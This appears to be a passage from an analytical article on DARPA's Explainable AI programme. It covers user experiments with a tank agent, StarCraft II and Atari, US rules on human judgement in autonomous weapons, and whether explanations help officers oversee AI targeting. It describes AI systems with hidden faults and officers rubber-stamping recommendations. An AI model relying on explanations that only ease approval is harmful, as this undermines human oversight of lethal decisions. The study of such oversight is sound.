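About 12,700 people took part in the experiments, around 10,800 of them on their own, for example through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small tasks. A researcher guided the other 1,900. Yet DARPA's *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) Frequently Asked Questions* (2016) had told bidders that the intended user was an expert in the task, though not in AI. Few of the people who took part alone online are likely to have been experts of this kind, such as intelligence analysts or drone operators.

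In 2021 the programme's managers and the head of its evaluation concluded that XAI had no universal solution, because different users need different explanations. They also found evidence that training a model to explain its answers can improve the answers, though this may not hold in every case. For example, a network that has to name a woodpecker and mention the red spot on its crown gets more correction during training than one that only has to name the bird. They were intrigued by a Berkeley finding that users trusted a system more when it could take their advice as well as explain itself.

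These people were judging their own programme. They admitted some failures, including the missing computational model, but individual experiments are a better check on claims that explanations helped users.

### Two experiments with simulated combat

In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals*, Anderson, Dodge and colleagues (2019) asked 124 people with no training in AI to predict what an AI-controlled tank would attack. Two of the researchers, Alan Fern and Margaret Burnett, were also on Oregon State University's team in the DARPA programme. At each of 14 decisions, participants picked one of four parts of a map and then saw what the tank did. One group saw only this, while the others also saw heatmaps of the inputs that mattered, bars showing the points the AI expected to gain or lose, or both.

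Each bar stood for one of six kinds of gain or loss, such as destroying an enemy fort or damaging a friendly one. In situation s, the AI chose the attack a with the highest total

Q(s, a) = Σ_c Q_c(s, a)

where Q_c is the future score it expected from kind c. The bars showed the Q_c values themselves, so they were completely faithful to this last step of the calculation, although a neural network had produced each value.

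People who saw both kinds of explanation described the AI's strategy significantly better than people who saw neither, but they did not consistently predict its decisions better. No group improved over the 14 decisions. On three decisions, the people with both explanations did worst and the people with none did best. On one of these, a participant without explanations correctly expected the tank to attack the enemy with the lowest health, while some of those with both explanations tried to weigh everything they had seen. Predictions matter more than descriptions in military systems because an operator has to anticipate what a machine will do.

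In *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models*, Druce, Niehaus and colleagues (2021) report a better result from another DARPA team, led by the company Charles River Analytics. People with moderate experience of the strategy game StarCraft II played a small combat game in which they could let an AI control some of their troops. The researchers built the AI to fail in about a third of enemy attacks. One version failed whenever an enemy was in the bottom left of the map and the player had an odd number of marines.

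Participants played without the AI, then with it, and then again after studying explanations of its recorded actions. Their understanding and scores improved after the explanations but did not improve significantly without them. Participants got better at choosing when to use the AI, and many learned to work around its faults, for example by using their own troops to draw enemies out of the bottom left.

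The paper doesn't state how many people took part. The planted faults followed rules that fit in one sentence, so each had a short, correct explanation. A fault that arises in ordinary training may not follow such a rule.

### Before, during and after an operation

A commander who decides in advance where to use a system needs to know the conditions in which it fails. The StarCraft experiment is good evidence that explanations can help with this, at least for simple faults. But the team's first attempt, in a version of the game that was more complicated but still simpler than real operations, had little success. The researchers concluded that the hour participants had for the explanations was too short to cover the AI's many behaviours.

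Wrong ideas about the AI were also hard to correct. Some participants gave up on it after a few failures. Others understood a correct explanation but rejected it because no human would fail that way. Druce and colleagues made some progress by showing clear examples of good and bad behaviour side by side and having people read the explanations aloud. A commander's staff could do the same in training, though it takes time.

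During an operation there may be no time for explanations. Druce and colleagues ruled out explanations during play because their AI was too complex to explain in real time. In the tank experiment, participants had eight minutes for most decisions, yet those shown both heatmaps and bars ran out of time on 17 occasions, compared with 10 for the other three groups combined. Showing both also added more time than the sum of what each added alone. An operator with seconds to decide can probably use only a signal learned beforehand, such as a warning that current conditions match a known weakness.

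Weapons testers are in a better position because they can check whatever an explanation suggests. The tank never seemed to attack friendly forces when it had another choice, so its behaviour gave no sign of a problem. The bars showed that it predicted heavy penalties for harming friends even when it attacked enemies. It had learned to make these predictions during training, when it sometimes attacked at random. Only eight of the 124 participants noticed the problem, and all eight had seen the bars.

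Druce and colleagues found a more serious fault in an AI that played the Atari game Amidar about as well as a person. At first it seemed to dodge enemies cleverly, but they could not get sensible explanations of its moves. They then removed enemies, moved the player or marked parts of the board as already visited, and its score plummeted each time. The AI had memorised good moves for familiar situations, so there was no general reason behind them to explain. Incoherent explanations are therefore a good reason to test a system in changed conditions, although coherent ones don't show that it would pass.

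An investigator has time but depends on records. If the armed forces have kept the inputs, the version of the model and a copy of what the operator saw, the investigator can run the model again with one thing changed. This can still be difficult, because the change an investigator is interested in might not match a simple change to the inputs. For example, an investigator might want to know whether a vision system would have detected a pedestrian in brighter clothing, but the system's inputs are pixels, and changing some pixels is not the same as changing the clothes.

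Many changes might have prevented the same accident. Druce and colleagues use an example from philosophy in which some flowers die because nobody watered them. The Queen of England could have watered them, but people blame the gardener. After a mistaken strike, an investigator might find that a sharper image, a better model or another minute of checking would each have prevented it. The model's calculations can't show which of these somebody had a duty to provide.

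### Human judgement and traceability in US policy

The main US rules on weapons with autonomous functions are in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Weapons must also have performed well under realistic conditions, and any use of AI must be consistent with the department's ethical principles for AI.

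Traceability is one of those principles, which the department adopted in 2020. Under it, staff should have an appropriate understanding of the technology and how it was developed and operates, supported by auditable methods, data sources and documents. Good records and training could meet much of this requirement. Neither the principle nor the phrase about human judgement specifies how much an operator must know about the reasons for a particular recommendation.

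The directive may be changing. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that a presidential memorandum in June 2026 ordered the department to update it within 90 days and then review it every year. According to a summary by Small Wars Journal (2026), the memorandum's standard for assurance is that AI be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. A system could meet all four conditions even if no one could explain its outputs, just as a driver can steer and stop a car without understanding the engine.

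Also in June, the Senate Armed Services Committee finished a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, systems would have to let commanders and operators exercise "ultimate human responsibility".

It is less clear how such rules apply to software that only recommends targets. The directive's definitions depend mainly on the human operator's role in selecting targets (Congressional Research Service, 2026). If a person formally makes the selection, a weapon may count as less autonomous even when that person nearly always accepts the software's recommendations. CSIS would treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps from finding a target to striking it, as a weapon system. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't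 Need an Overhaul* instead proposes tightening the existing definitions. Either change could determine whether the rules cover the analyst in DARPA's first problem as well as the operator in its second.

### Whether explanations give people control

People who favour explanations can argue that human judgement means little without them. An officer who sees only "weapons depot, 93%" can accept or distrust the label, but has nothing to examine. If the software also shows that it relied on two trucks being loaded outside the building, the officer can look at the image and ask whether a food warehouse would look the same. The StarCraft players also controlled their AI better once they knew why it failed.

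The opposing argument is that an explanation may only make approval easier. In civilian experiments, explanations have often led people to accept more wrong advice. At a hearing in Washington, critics warned that AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate (Oliverio, 2026). If they are right, an explanation gives officers more to read when they already have too little time. The file will contain a reason and an officer's approval even if nobody compared the reason with the evidence. The officer could then bear responsibility for a decision that the software had in effect made.

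Which argument is right probably depends on what the officer has besides the explanation. An officer with an hour and a recent photograph from another source can check whether the trucks are still there and what they are carrying. An officer with 20 seconds and no other source can only judge whether the explanation sounds reasonable, which it may even when the target is wrong. The authority to refuse also matters, because an officer who expects trouble for every refusal may approve a target despite doubts. Official procedures could set minimum review times and require a second source. The Cove, an Australian Army publication, has printed five draft procedures for units to consider while they wait for formal doctrine on AI targeting.

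Approval rates can't show whether officers are checking the software's recommendations. Suppose the software recommends 1,000 targets, of which 50 are wrong, and two officers each approve 95% of them and reject 50. A careful officer might reject exactly the wrong ones, while an officer who rejects 50 at random will approve 47 or 48 of the wrong ones on average.

An armed force could distinguish the two in exercises by planting wrong recommendations and counting how many its officers catch. Running the exercises with and without explanations, under the time limits of real operations, would show whether the explanations help. The StarCraft experiment came fairly close to such a test, but its participants were video-game players who had time to study the AI's faults before the next attack.
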